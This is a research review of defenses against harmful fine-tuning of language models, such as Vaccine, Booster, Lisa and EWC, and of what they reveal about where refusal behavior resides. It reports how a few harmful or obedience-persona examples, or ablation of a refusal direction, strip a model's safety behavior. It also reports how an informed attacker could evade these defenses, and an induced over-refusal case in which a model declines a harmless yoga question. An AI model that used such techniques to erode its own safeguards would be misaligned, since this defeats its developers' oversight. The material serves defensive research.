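# What defenses against harmful fine-tuning reveal about where safety behavior resides

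## What are the two accounts of where safety behavior sits, and how could a defense test them?

Harmful fine-tuning weakens an aligned language model's safety behavior by training the model further on data that is wholly or partly harmful. A few dozen examples can be enough to stop a model from declining harmful requests. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, counted more than twenty defenses from a single year. Most defenses assume that safety behavior sits in a particular place, such as the model's hidden states, a direction of its weights, certain layers or the first words of a reply. Each of these defenses is therefore a rough test of its own assumption. If protecting a place preserves safety behavior, that place probably matters, though several difficulties make this inference uncertain.

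### Models, fine-tuning and control of the weights

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model is likely to respond to a question with another question, and that it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, first on example conversations and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to reward some replies over others. Part of this second training is for safety. The result is an aligned model, which helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. An explicit decline is called a refusal, but a reply can also be safe without refusing, for example if it gives a legal warning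 and nothing a wrongdoer could use.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs a prompt with a target reply, and the procedure looks for the weight update Δθ, the difference between the parameters after and before, that makes the target replies most probable. In symbols it minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the aligned model's parameters, s for the standing instructions, u for the user's message and a for the target reply. No term in the expression refers to safety. Whatever happens to refusal while the model learns to summarize dialogues or write database queries is a side effect.

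Much of this work uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA also keeps the weight update separate, so researchers can inspect, shrink or project it.

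Which defenses are possible depends on who runs the training. In the service that Hossain and colleagues describe, a company aligns a model, customers upload their own data, and the company trains and hosts the result without repeating the expensive safety training. The customer never holds the weights. Such a provider can filter the upload, mix in safety examples, forbid changes to some layers, repair the weight update afterwards and test the model before release. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a defense designed for this kind of provider. The provider first fine-tunes the model and runs a safety test. If the model fails, the provider scores each training example by how strongly its effect on the weights runs against a measure of safety, removes the worst examples and trains again. If no amount of filtering produces a model that passes, the provider turns the customer away.

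None of that works on someone who has downloaded the weights, because they choose the data, the length of training and the learning rate, and can skip every protective step. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights before release. Tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive later changes to the weights, are the most ambitious attempt at this. Researchers commonly sort defenses by stage: alignment-stage defenses act before the customer's training, fine-tuning-stage defenses during it, and post-tuning defenses after it. An alignment-stage defense can in principle work both for open weights and for fine-tuning through a provider, while the other two kinds need a provider to apply them.

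### The finding of 2023 and whether it still holds

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem on two models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, and the other was Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 to 5. Their main measure is the share of replies that received the worst rating.

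Before fine-tuning, that share was 1.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised it to 88.8 percent, and on a hundred to 91.8 percent. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with ten examples and 80.0 percent with a hundred. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalized well beyond the answers they were trained on.

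A second kind of data contained nothing harmful. It consisted of ten short conversations in which the model took on a new identity defined by obedience and carried out innocent tasks. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies with the worst harmfulness rating to 87.3 percent of the harmful instructions, and Llama-2-7b-Chat did so for as many as 72.1 percent. Without training, the instruction to adopt the identity did not jailbreak either model.

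Purely benign data also did damage, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. Adding a hundred of them to a hundred harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above its level before fine-tuning.

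The basic result has held up on later open models. In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues repeated the attack on six aligned models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. The models refused 91 to 100 percent of harmful test prompts before the attack and at most 6 percent after training on a hundred harmful examples. But all six models date from 2024, and the researchers trained them directly, with no data filter or release test, so the numbers may not carry over to the newest closed models. Benign data also remains a problem. Hu and colleagues built their filter because screening for visibly harmful content misses examples that look innocent but still erode safety.

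Comparing such numbers within one study is much more reliable than comparing them across studies, which differ in their measures and datasets. Many defense papers report a harmful score, the percentage of replies to harmful test prompts that a classifier judges unsafe. Others report a StrongREJECT score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how fully a reply complies with a harmful request. Neither is simply the reverse of a refusal rate. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal detector with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies and found 9,653 disagreements. In 92 percent of these, the reply contained no refusal phrase but the classifier judged it safe. A low score can also result from a model producing incoherent replies. When Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, altered the internal activations of a Llama model, its refusal rate dropped from 97.4 to 1.6 percent,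 but its StrongREJECT score was only 0.07 because more than half of the replies had become incoherent or leaked harmful content only in part. Datasets vary too. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 24 defenses and found that over 60 percent had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

### Two accounts and a third possibility

According to the localized refusal mechanism account, safety behavior depends on a small, identifiable part of the network. This account includes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that changing this part changes refusal and little else, and the second is that keeping it intact keeps refusal intact. The best-known evidence is for the first claim, but a defense needs the second to be true.

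That evidence is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Inside the network every token carries a long vector of numbers, its activation, to which each layer adds its own contribution. Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer, at the template tokens that stand between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and position they averaged the two groups and subtracted:

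r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. They then used a separate validation set to pick the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed, best induced refusal when added, and least disturbed other behavior.

Removal means subtracting from each activation x its component along the direction. With r̂ for the vector r scaled to length one,

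x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx)

at all layers and all positions, so that the model can no longer represent anything along r̂. Addition means x′ = x + r, at the one layer the vector came from. The study covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the pattern was the same in each. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, removal took the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 95 percent to 1 percent, about as low as fine-tuning on 243 harmful examples took it. Addition made models refuse innocent requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

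Removing refusal changed little else, which matters at least as much for locating safety behavior. After the experimenters made the removal permanent by editing the weights, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9 before. The edited Llama-3 8B's answers to harmless prompts were nearly indistinguishable from the original's. When asked which of several requests it should reject, it still picked out the harmful ones, though its reasons no longer made sense. The model seems to have lost refusal but kept its character. However, the observations of the 8B model come from a handful of examples, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell, so refusal is not perfectly separate from the rest of the model's behavior.

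The direction also predates safety training. Arditi and colleagues took it from each of four chat models and found that harmful instructions also activated it in the corresponding base models. Safety training seems to have attached refusal to a representation the base model already had. They cautioned that the direction might represent harm or danger more than refusal, and they described their result as an existence proof.

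Later work indicates that refusal probably does not lie along a single line through activation space, though a small region remains a fair description. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining for safety and declining for lack of ability, and found distinct directions. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing.

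The distributed account attributes safety behavior to the assistant's character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is a model of assistants' behavior in general. Applied to refusal, it would mean that no separate rule or component produces refusals. The network would refuse to help with a poisoning because it predicts what the Assistant would say next, and the Assistant is the sort of character who would not help.

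On this account, a target reply that cheerfully helps with a crime teaches the model how to answer that request and also gives it evidence about who is speaking. This would explain why ten examples generalize across 11 categories of harm, and why ten harmless conversations about an obedient identity did nearly as much damage as explicitly harmful ones. Those conversations also trained the model to open its replies with words of agreement, however, so the 2023 result is not conclusive. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad data leads to broad harmful behavior, also supports this account, as does Zhong and Li's finding that pushing a model toward a compliant persona suppresses its refusals.

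The two accounts can overlap. A broad character could produce refusals through a narrow channel, and removing that channel would stop them whether or not a broader character lay behind it. The accounts differ on what else should change when refusal changes. If refusal is one expression of the assistant character, training that destroys it should usually disturb honesty, tone or concern for the user as well, and a defense that protects only the channel would leave those traits unprotected.

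A third possibility is that safety has no special place because it is a thin change spread over the weights, and further training of any kind wears it away. Qi and colleagues leaned toward this view when they described "relatively surface-level changes to the model." The ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took only five training steps. Benign data also erodes safety, and it eroded more with larger learning rates, which move the weights further, or smaller batches, which move them less steadily.

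The 2023 results, though, are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of this idea. One pass through Alpaca's roughly fifty thousand examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety far less than training on ten harmful examples did, and the damage from benign data was greater for malware and fraud than for other categories, so content matters as well as quantity. Even the damage from benign data has another possible explanation. Qi and colleagues mention that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and training on a dataset in which the assistant always complies could shift the model toward helpfulness.

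Five interventions make the differences between the accounts clearer. A defender can freeze a region of the model so that its weights can't change, or project the weight update, keeping only the part that lies in a safety subspace, a set of directions that supposedly carry safety and little else. A defender can also replay safety data during the customer's training, or train the model to recover safe behavior later in a reply, so that safety no longer depends on the opening tokens. Finally, an experimenter can change the persona the model enacts without introducing harmful content.

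| Intervention | Localized refusal mechanism | Assistant character | Thin change, no special place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a region | Refusal survives if the region is the right one; freezing as much elsewhere does not help | Little protection, since the remaining weights can still shift the character | Helps only by reducing how much the model learns, wherever the region is |
| Projecting the weight update | Refusal returns and the customer's task survives | Refusal may return while other traits stay altered | No better than shrinking the whole update equally |
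| Replaying safety data | Examples of refusal are enough | Examples of refusal protect refusal; other traits need wider examples | Works while it keeps pace with the new data, then fades |
| Spreading safety over more tokens | Large gain if the opening tokens were the place, otherwise little | Some gain, as the model learns to return to character in mid-reply | Gain in proportion to the extra safety training |
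| Changing the persona | Refusal stays if the region is untouched | Refusal changes along with the persona | No more effect than other training of the same size |

Weaker versions of each account would make some entries in the table less clear-cut. The persona row most directly distinguishes the character account from its rivals, and the freezing and projection rows best distinguish safety behavior that has a specific location in the model from safety behavior that is only a shallow change to it.

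### Why a defense's success or failure is not yet an answer

Finding where a network computes something does not show where one can change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, such as the city or country where something is located. They located each fact with causal tracing, scrambling the model's representation of the subject until it lost the answer, then restoring the original internal state at one group of layers at a time and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited each fact, replacing the true answer with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this at layers throughout the network.

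Edits did not work best where tracing had found the fact. At the layer that the editing method uses by default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 percent. Erasing facts and reinforcing them gave similar results. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They therefore see where a fact is stored and where to edit it as separate questions.

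The lesson applies only partly to refusal. The facts were short English completions in small models, and Arditi and colleagues did change refusal at the place they had found. Their experiment leaves open whether anyone can defend refusal there. It shows that removing a direction can break refusal, but a defense would work only if no other intervention could break it.

Suppose a defender freezes half of a model's layers, and the model still refuses harmful requests after training on a harmful dataset. The frozen layers may hold the refusal mechanism, or freezing half the layers may simply have slowed learning, in which case refusal would have survived whichever half the defender chose. The same uncertainty affects every defense that restricts training or shrinks the weight update. Hossain and colleagues ask for accuracy on the customer's own task alongside the safety figures because low accuracy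 can be a first sign of slowed learning. High accuracy doesn't rule it out, however, because a model can learn an easy task and still have had too little freedom to unlearn refusal.

Refusal can collapse despite the freeze even if it depended on the frozen layers. Those layers may still compute exactly what they did before, while training changes later layers so that they no longer use the result. The collapse therefore doesn't establish that the defender protected the wrong place.

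A matched control deals with the first error. It restricts training, or changes the weights, by the same amount somewhere else. Lee and colleagues froze the lowest 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and beside that run froze 18 layers counted from the other end. Only a difference between the two runs is evidence about place. (Since 18 is more than half of 32, the two sets share four layers, so even this control is not quite clean.) For a projected weight update the counterpart is uniform shrinkage. If P is the projection and ΔW the update to a weight matrix, the defended model receives PΔW and the control receives cΔW, where

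c = ‖PΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

Both updates are then the same size, but only the defended model's update has the chosen orientation. For a direction in the activations, as in Zhong and Li's experiments, the control is to remove a random direction at the same layer.

A random control has to match the targeted deletion on the right quantity. Lee and colleagues also repaired models by deleting the two strongest components of the weight update, and compared this with deleting two random ones. The random pair made up less of the update's total size, so they did not take the comparison as proof that those particular components mattered.

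Testing a defense against an attacker who knows how it works avoids the second error. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool image classifiers, adopted this standard after several defenses that had looked sound failed as soon as attackers learned how they worked. Here, an informed attacker might know which layers are frozen and train the rest, or know that the defender will delete the strongest components of the update and train so that the change is spread across many weak ones. Defenders have often not tested against such an attacker. According to Lee and colleagues, the most direct defense based on locating safety behavior, which freezes a band of middle layers, had been tested on ordinary instruction data and on backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training), but never against someone who knew which layers were frozen. Testers must also run the same attack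 on the undefended model, because an attack that fails there can't show whether the defense works.

If a defense holds against an attacker who knows about it while its matched control fails, that is strong evidence that safety behavior resides in the part of the model that the defense protects. If the defense does no better than its control, the result is not evidence about location, however low the harmful score. A defense may also beat its control on ordinary harmful data but fail against an attacker who knows about it. In that case, the protected region matters to the way training usually removes refusal, but refusal can also be removed in other ways. None of these comparisons tests the character account unless the experimenter also measures something besides refusal, because a model that still declines harmful requests may have changed in every other respect.

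## What do Vaccine, Booster and Lisa show by protecting the whole network?

Vaccine, Booster and Lisa, three defenses from 2024, each protect the whole network, which leaves no other part to protect as a matched control. Vaccine trains every layer to tolerate disturbed hidden states, Booster slows learning from harmful data, and Lisa repeatedly returns to safety data during the customer's training. The same group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed all three, drawing on research into catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old skills when it trains on new ones. If harmful fine-tuning removes safety behavior through ordinary forgetting, that behavior need not reside in a special part of the network, and general remedies for forgetting should help preserve it.

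In each experiment, the researchers take a base model, usually Llama2-7B, and give it supervised safety training on harmful questions paired with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers rated for safety. Then, acting as the customer, they mix harmful question-and-answer pairs into an ordinary dataset and fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA. The ordinary dataset is most often SST2, where the task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Afterwards they measure the model's harmful score on unseen questions and its accuracy on the customer's task. For comparison, they put a model with ordinary safety training through the same steps.

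### Training against drift in the hidden states

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) ran the safety examples through an aligned model before and after the customer's training and measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved. Attention layers pass information between tokens. The more harmful examples the customer's data contained, the further the outputs moved and the more the model's loss on the safety examples rose. In one run, the outputs began to move sharply at about step 1,000 and the loss had begun to climb by about step 1,500. Huang and colleagues named this movement harmful embedding drift and identified it as the cause of the broken alignment.

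That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because any change to the weights produces some drift. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW, the new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

and ΔWx is the drift. Drift and damage could therefore rise together simply because both depend on how far the weights move. Vaccine itself is a better test of the idea, because it makes the model more tolerant of drift and then checks whether safety behavior lasts longer.

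Vaccine changes only the safety training. Its objective is

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

where w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a harmful question, yᵢ for its safe answer and L for the usual training loss. The perturbation ε consists of one vector εₗ for each layer l, which the method adds to that layer's output. In words, the inner step finds the disturbance of limited size that does most to make the safe answers improbable, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the safe answers stay probable anyway.

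A simple approximation solves the inner step. A small disturbance changes the loss by about Σₗ εₗᵀgₗ, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output. If the total length of ε can't exceed ρ, this sum is largest when every εₗ points along its own gradient:

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

with g standing for the gradients of all the layers strung together. Each training step then takes two passes through the model. The first runs a batch of safety examples normally and collects gₗ at every layer. The second runs the same batch with εₗ added at each layer, and the optimizer uses the resulting gradient to update the weights. Safety training takes about twice as long as usual, but the provider does it only once for all customers.

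Vaccine's original results, from 2024, were modest. With 1,000 customer examples from the SST2 film reviews, 10 percent of them harmful, the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 48.2, against 55.2 for ordinary safety training. With 20 percent harmful data, the scores were 56.6 and 60.0. The largest gap, 9.8 points, was with 5 percent harmful data. The Vaccine model learned the customer's task almost as well as the ordinary one, with accuracies of 93.8 and 94.4 percent when 10 percent of the data was harmful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that required longer training, Vaccine lowered the harmful score only from 68.4 to 65.0.

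Vaccine's gain depends on the direction of the perturbation, not just on training under noise. Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based perturbation with random noise of various strengths. At one strength, the harmful score was 56.0 and task accuracy fell to 73.8 percent, compared with 49.0 and 93.6 percent for a gradient-based perturbation. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to as little as 16.6, but accuracy then fell to 46.6 percent, slightly worse than guessing between two labels.

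These experiments provide limited evidence about safety behavior because of the models they started with. Before any customer data, the Vaccine model already gave unsafe replies to 43.8 percent of the test questions, so the 10 percent mixture added only 4.4 points. The researchers had given a base model a small amount of supervised safety training, without the reinforcement learning that helps to shape commercial assistants. A model that fails more than two-fifths of the test before the attack has little safety behavior to lose, so the experiment provides little evidence about an established assistant character. Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model with no safety training scored 34.2 after training on clean SST2 data, lower than either aligned model, but it may simply have learned to answer everything with a one-word label.

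### Which layers the perturbation needs

Vaccine perturbs all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) perturbed only the first layers and varied how many. With 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 layers perturbed and rose to 23.75 with all 32, so adding the last ten or so layers made the defense worse. Those layers also had small gradients on harmful question-and-answer pairs, which suggested using gradient size to choose layers without trying every combination.

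Their method, T-Vaccine, gives each layer a score sₗ, the length of the loss gradient at that layer's output on a batch of harmful data. It converts the scores to probabilities,

pₗ = sₗ / Σₖ sₖ

and recalculates them at regular intervals. At each training step it draws eight layers at random according to these probabilities, perturbs and trains those eight, and freezes the rest. At 10 percent harmful data T-Vaccine's harmful score was 14.97, against 23.75 for Vaccine and 30.94 for ordinary safety training. At 40 percent the three scores were 48.30, 59.88 and 79.24. Because frozen layers take up less memory, the safety training also fits on a consumer graphics card.

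Liu and colleagues describe the layers with large gradients as safety-critical and the last ones as irrelevant to safety. The result does point toward the earlier two-thirds of the network, but that is too much of it to count as a small, identifiable part, and the result has other possible explanations. Perturbing the first 20 layers also disturbs the last 12, because the effects pass through every later layer. The bound ρ applies to the perturbation as a whole, so leaving out 12 layers gives the other 20 a larger share. T-Vaccine also trains fewer layers at each step than Vaccine does, which could help for reasons unrelated to safety. The main experiments lack the most useful control, a version of T-Vaccine that draws its eight layers with equal probability.

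### Making harmful data slower to learn from

Vaccine's safety training uses only safe answers. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added harmful answers to simulate a small attack during safety training. They had found that training on harmful data alone quickly raised a model's harmful score, while training on SST2 alone hardly changed it. They call a single training step on harmful data a harmful perturbation, and Booster tries to weaken the effect of such steps.

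Its objective is

min over w of f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w′)], with w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here f is the loss on safe answers and h is the loss on harmful answers. The weights would move to w′ after one step of length α in the direction that lowers h fastest. The bracketed term is how much h would fall in that step, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the fall. For a small step, the fall is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty flattens h around the aligned model and harmful examples produce smaller gradients there.

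The exact gradient of the bracket would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Booster leaves them out and updates the weights with

∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]

Each training step needs three passes: one on safe examples, one on harmful examples, and another on the same harmful examples after the simulated step. This training took about three times as long as ordinary safety training.

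These experiments used a different selection of safety data than Vaccine did, and the models started much safer. After training on clean SST2 data, the model with ordinary safety training had a harmful score of 1.3. Huang and colleagues ran all three defenses in this setting, so it provides the best original comparison. The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B. The last column shows scores after training on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

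| Defense | SST2, 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | SST2, 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | SST2, 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | AlpacaEval, 700 examples, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 33.7 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 40.7 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 55.2 | 73.8 | 43.4 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 39.1 | 51.5 | 14.3 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 25.5 | 50.9 | 36.7 |

Booster did best in the three SST2 settings without any loss of task accuracy. It also worked well on newer models, lowering the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B. But its protection wore off as training continued. The harmful score was 3.8 with 500 customer examples and 50.9 with 2,500. A flat region around the starting weights would produce this pattern, because enough training steps would move the weights out of it. Booster also helped little on AlpacaEval, where the researchers trained for 100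 passes over the data instead of 20.

The loss on harmful answers started high and fell steeply after ordinary safety training, whereas with Booster it started lower and fell slowly. The lower starting loss means that the Booster model assigned harmful answers a higher probability, so Booster doesn't work by making them especially improbable. Its replies to harmful questions were still about as safe at the start as those of the model with ordinary safety training.

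The method is sensitive to its settings. With 50 harmful examples in the simulated attack, the harmful score was 5.1, but with 20 it was 54.0. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than with no defense. The simulation also drew its harmful data from the same distribution as the customer's harmful data, which a provider might not be able to do. Independent researchers have since tested Booster and T-Vaccine against a wider range of attacks.

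Vaccine and Booster work on different quantities, so a provider could use both. Booster's developers tried this with 500 safety examples and lowered the average harmful score from 45.1 for Booster alone to 41.2. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) built a similar hybrid and measured explicit refusals separately from harmful content. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training with Vaccine, Booster or the hybrid, then trained each model on 500 harmful pairs and no benign data. Before the harmful training, all three models refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the hybrid refused two, Vaccine three and Booster five. Yet the hybrid had the safest content according to OpenAI's moderation service, scoring 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine.

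Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing the hidden states mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves explicit refusal. They acknowledge that their evidence is weak. A difference of three prompts out of ten isn't statistically significant, and when they trained the hybrid again with identical settings, it refused four prompts instead of two. They also set λ to 0.001 by default, whereas the original Booster experiments used 5. In those experiments, even a λ of 0.1 left the harmful score at 25.6. Their Booster model may therefore have been close to one with ordinary safety training, and they had no undefended model to compare it with.

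The distinction itself still helps in interpreting the 2024 results, because a reply can lower the harmful score without being a refusal. In one sample reply, the Vaccine model answers a question about frightening a dog by recommending praise and treats, and the classifier rated that reply harmless. If much of Vaccine's gain came from replies like this, its lower harmful score would not show that it had preserved a refusal mechanism.

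### Returning to safety data during the customer's training

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the safety training alone and changes the fine-tuning on the customer's data. It starts from a simple form of replay, in which the provider trains on the safety data for K₁ steps, then on the customer's data for K₂ steps, and repeats the cycle. The aim is to find weights w that keep both losses low by minimizing f(w) + h(w), where f is again the loss on the safety data and h is now the loss on the customer's data.

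This partly worked when the provider divided the steps equally. With 10 percent harmful data, 500 steps of each kind gave a harmful score of 46.0, compared with 51.6 for no safety steps. But every safety step adds to the cost of serving a customer. With 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps, the score was 48.4, so more than two-fifths of the reduction was lost.

Huang and colleagues traced the problem to how far the weights move in each phase. In every cycle, 900 steps on the customer's data move the weights a long way toward a point that suits only that data, and 100 safety steps bring them only part of the way back. The gradient of the combined loss, which should shrink toward zero as training converges, fell at first and then grew. When the researchers gave 900 steps to safety and 100 to the customer's data, the weights moved less between phases and the gradient did approach zero.

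Lisa's remedy is to charge for distance. It adds a proximal term, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the point where the previous phase ended:

safety phase: w̃ₜ₊₁ = argmin over w of f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

customer phase: wₜ₊₁ = argmin over w of h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to Vaccine's ρ. Each phase can still reduce its own loss, but only without moving the weights far. Lisa is short for "lazy safety alignment." Huang and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about the losses, the procedure converges if ρ is large enough. In practice it added about 8 percent to training time.

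With 5,000 examples from SST2, 10 percent of them harmful, Lisa had a harmful score of 40.2, compared with 49.0 for the simple alternation and 51.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. All three models reached about 95 percent accuracy on the film reviews. At 30 percent harmful data, Lisa scored 43.6 and ordinary fine-tuning 53.6. As with Vaccine, the baseline was high, since both Lisa and ordinary fine-tuning scored close to 35 after training on clean data. At the 10 percent setting, Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the increase above that baseline. Using Vaccine for the safety training and Lisa for the customer's fine-tuning worked better than either alone, with an average harmful score of 32.9 across the mixtures, against 46.9 for Vaccine and 39.6 for Lisa.

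Lisa's protection also weakened as the customer's dataset grew, though more slowly than Booster's. In the Booster comparison, Lisa's harmful score rose from 10.6 with 500 examples to 51.5 with 2,500. These results fit the idea that safety behavior is a thin change, which replay protects only while there is enough of it relative to the new data. They don't rule out the other accounts, since more harmful examples also train the model further to bypass a refusal mechanism or play a different character.

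### How much of the protection comes from staying put

Lisa combines safety data with a proximal term, which limits how far the weights move, and Huang and colleagues tested each part alone. Safety data without the proximal term gave an average harmful score of 46.1. The proximal term without safety data gave 32.5, lower than the 39.6 of the full method, and held the score between 31 and 35 whatever the share of harmful data, which is roughly where the model began. However, accuracy on the customer's task was lower with the proximal term alone, averaging 87.0 percent compared with 94.8 for full Lisa. Most of the safety benefit in these tests therefore came from keeping the weights close to where they had been, while the safety data mainly let the model learn the task better at a given level of protection.

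Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, limits changes to the weights more selectively. It estimates how much performance on the earlier training depends on each weight and penalizes changes to the important weights more heavily. If safety behavior depended on a small set of weights that the customer's task didn't need, EWC should preserve safety with little loss of performance on that task.

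Vaccine tested this method for comparison and found that it preserved safety but considerably reduced accuracy. The harmful score was 50.6 (253 unsafe replies out of 500) for every mixture, from clean data to 20 percent harmful, so the model's overall behavior toward harmful questions had apparently stopped changing. Accuracy on the film reviews fell from 88.6 to 80.6 percent, compared with about 94 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Vaccine's own harmful score was lower at every mixture except 20 percent, but only because it started lower.

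EWC did much worse in Lisa's tests, which used five times as many examples. With 10 percent harmful data, its harmful score was 41.8 and its accuracy was 11.6 percent, so low that the model must often have failed to give a valid label. Under the same conditions, Lisa's proximal term alone, which treats all weights alike, had a harmful score of 32.3 and an accuracy of 87.3 percent. EWC, which singles out important weights, therefore did worse on both measures. This comparison is a rough version of the matched control that defenses based on location need, because Huang and colleagues didn't match the strength of the two penalties. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a few separable weights carry safety behavior.

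A further experiment suggests that the trade-off between safety and task performance depends on how much the customer's task requires the model to change. Huang and colleagues gave a model Vaccine's safety training and then applied EWC at several strengths during the customer's stage. On SST2, a medium penalty kept the harmful score at 44.6, close to the starting level of 43.8, with 92.2 percent accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the same penalty let the harmful score rise to 70.0. A penalty a thousand times stronger held it at 42.8, but the model then solved only 6.2 percent of the problems, compared with 20.2 percent without EWC. None of the penalties they tried let the model both learn the mathematics and keep its safety behavior. Sorting film reviews probably requires only a small change, which a model can make without losing much of that behavior.

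Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the constraint from one batch of training data to the next. Their loss is

(1 − βₜ) · (loss on the target reply) + βₜ · KL(model ‖ reference)

where the reference is a fixed copy of the safe model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. A risk estimate sₜ between 0 and 1 sets the balance at each training step:

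βₜ = βmin + (βmax − βmin) sₜ

The model mostly learns the target reply when the data is harmless, and mostly has to keep behaving like the reference when the data is risky. Either another language model estimates the risk by rating replies for harmfulness, or a simple classifier estimates it from the model's hidden state just before the reply starts. The classifier scored about 0.9 with both early and late layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information about harm is therefore available throughout much of the network, although this doesn't show which layers refusal depends on.

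Goel and colleagues took five instruction-tuned models, which had already been through full assistant training, and trained them for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. Without a defense, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.3 to 96.9 percent. It reached 86.3 percent with Vaccine, 69.0 percent with Lisa and 3.7 percent with the adaptive method. The results for Vaccine and Lisa were similar on the other four models. This attack is much harder to defend against than the mixtures of 2024, and Vaccine is at a disadvantage because it is meant to shape a model's initial safety training. Lisa's reduction of about 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B is substantial. But with either defense, all five models still gave harmful replies to most of the test prompts, even though their safety behavior was better established than that of the 2024 models.

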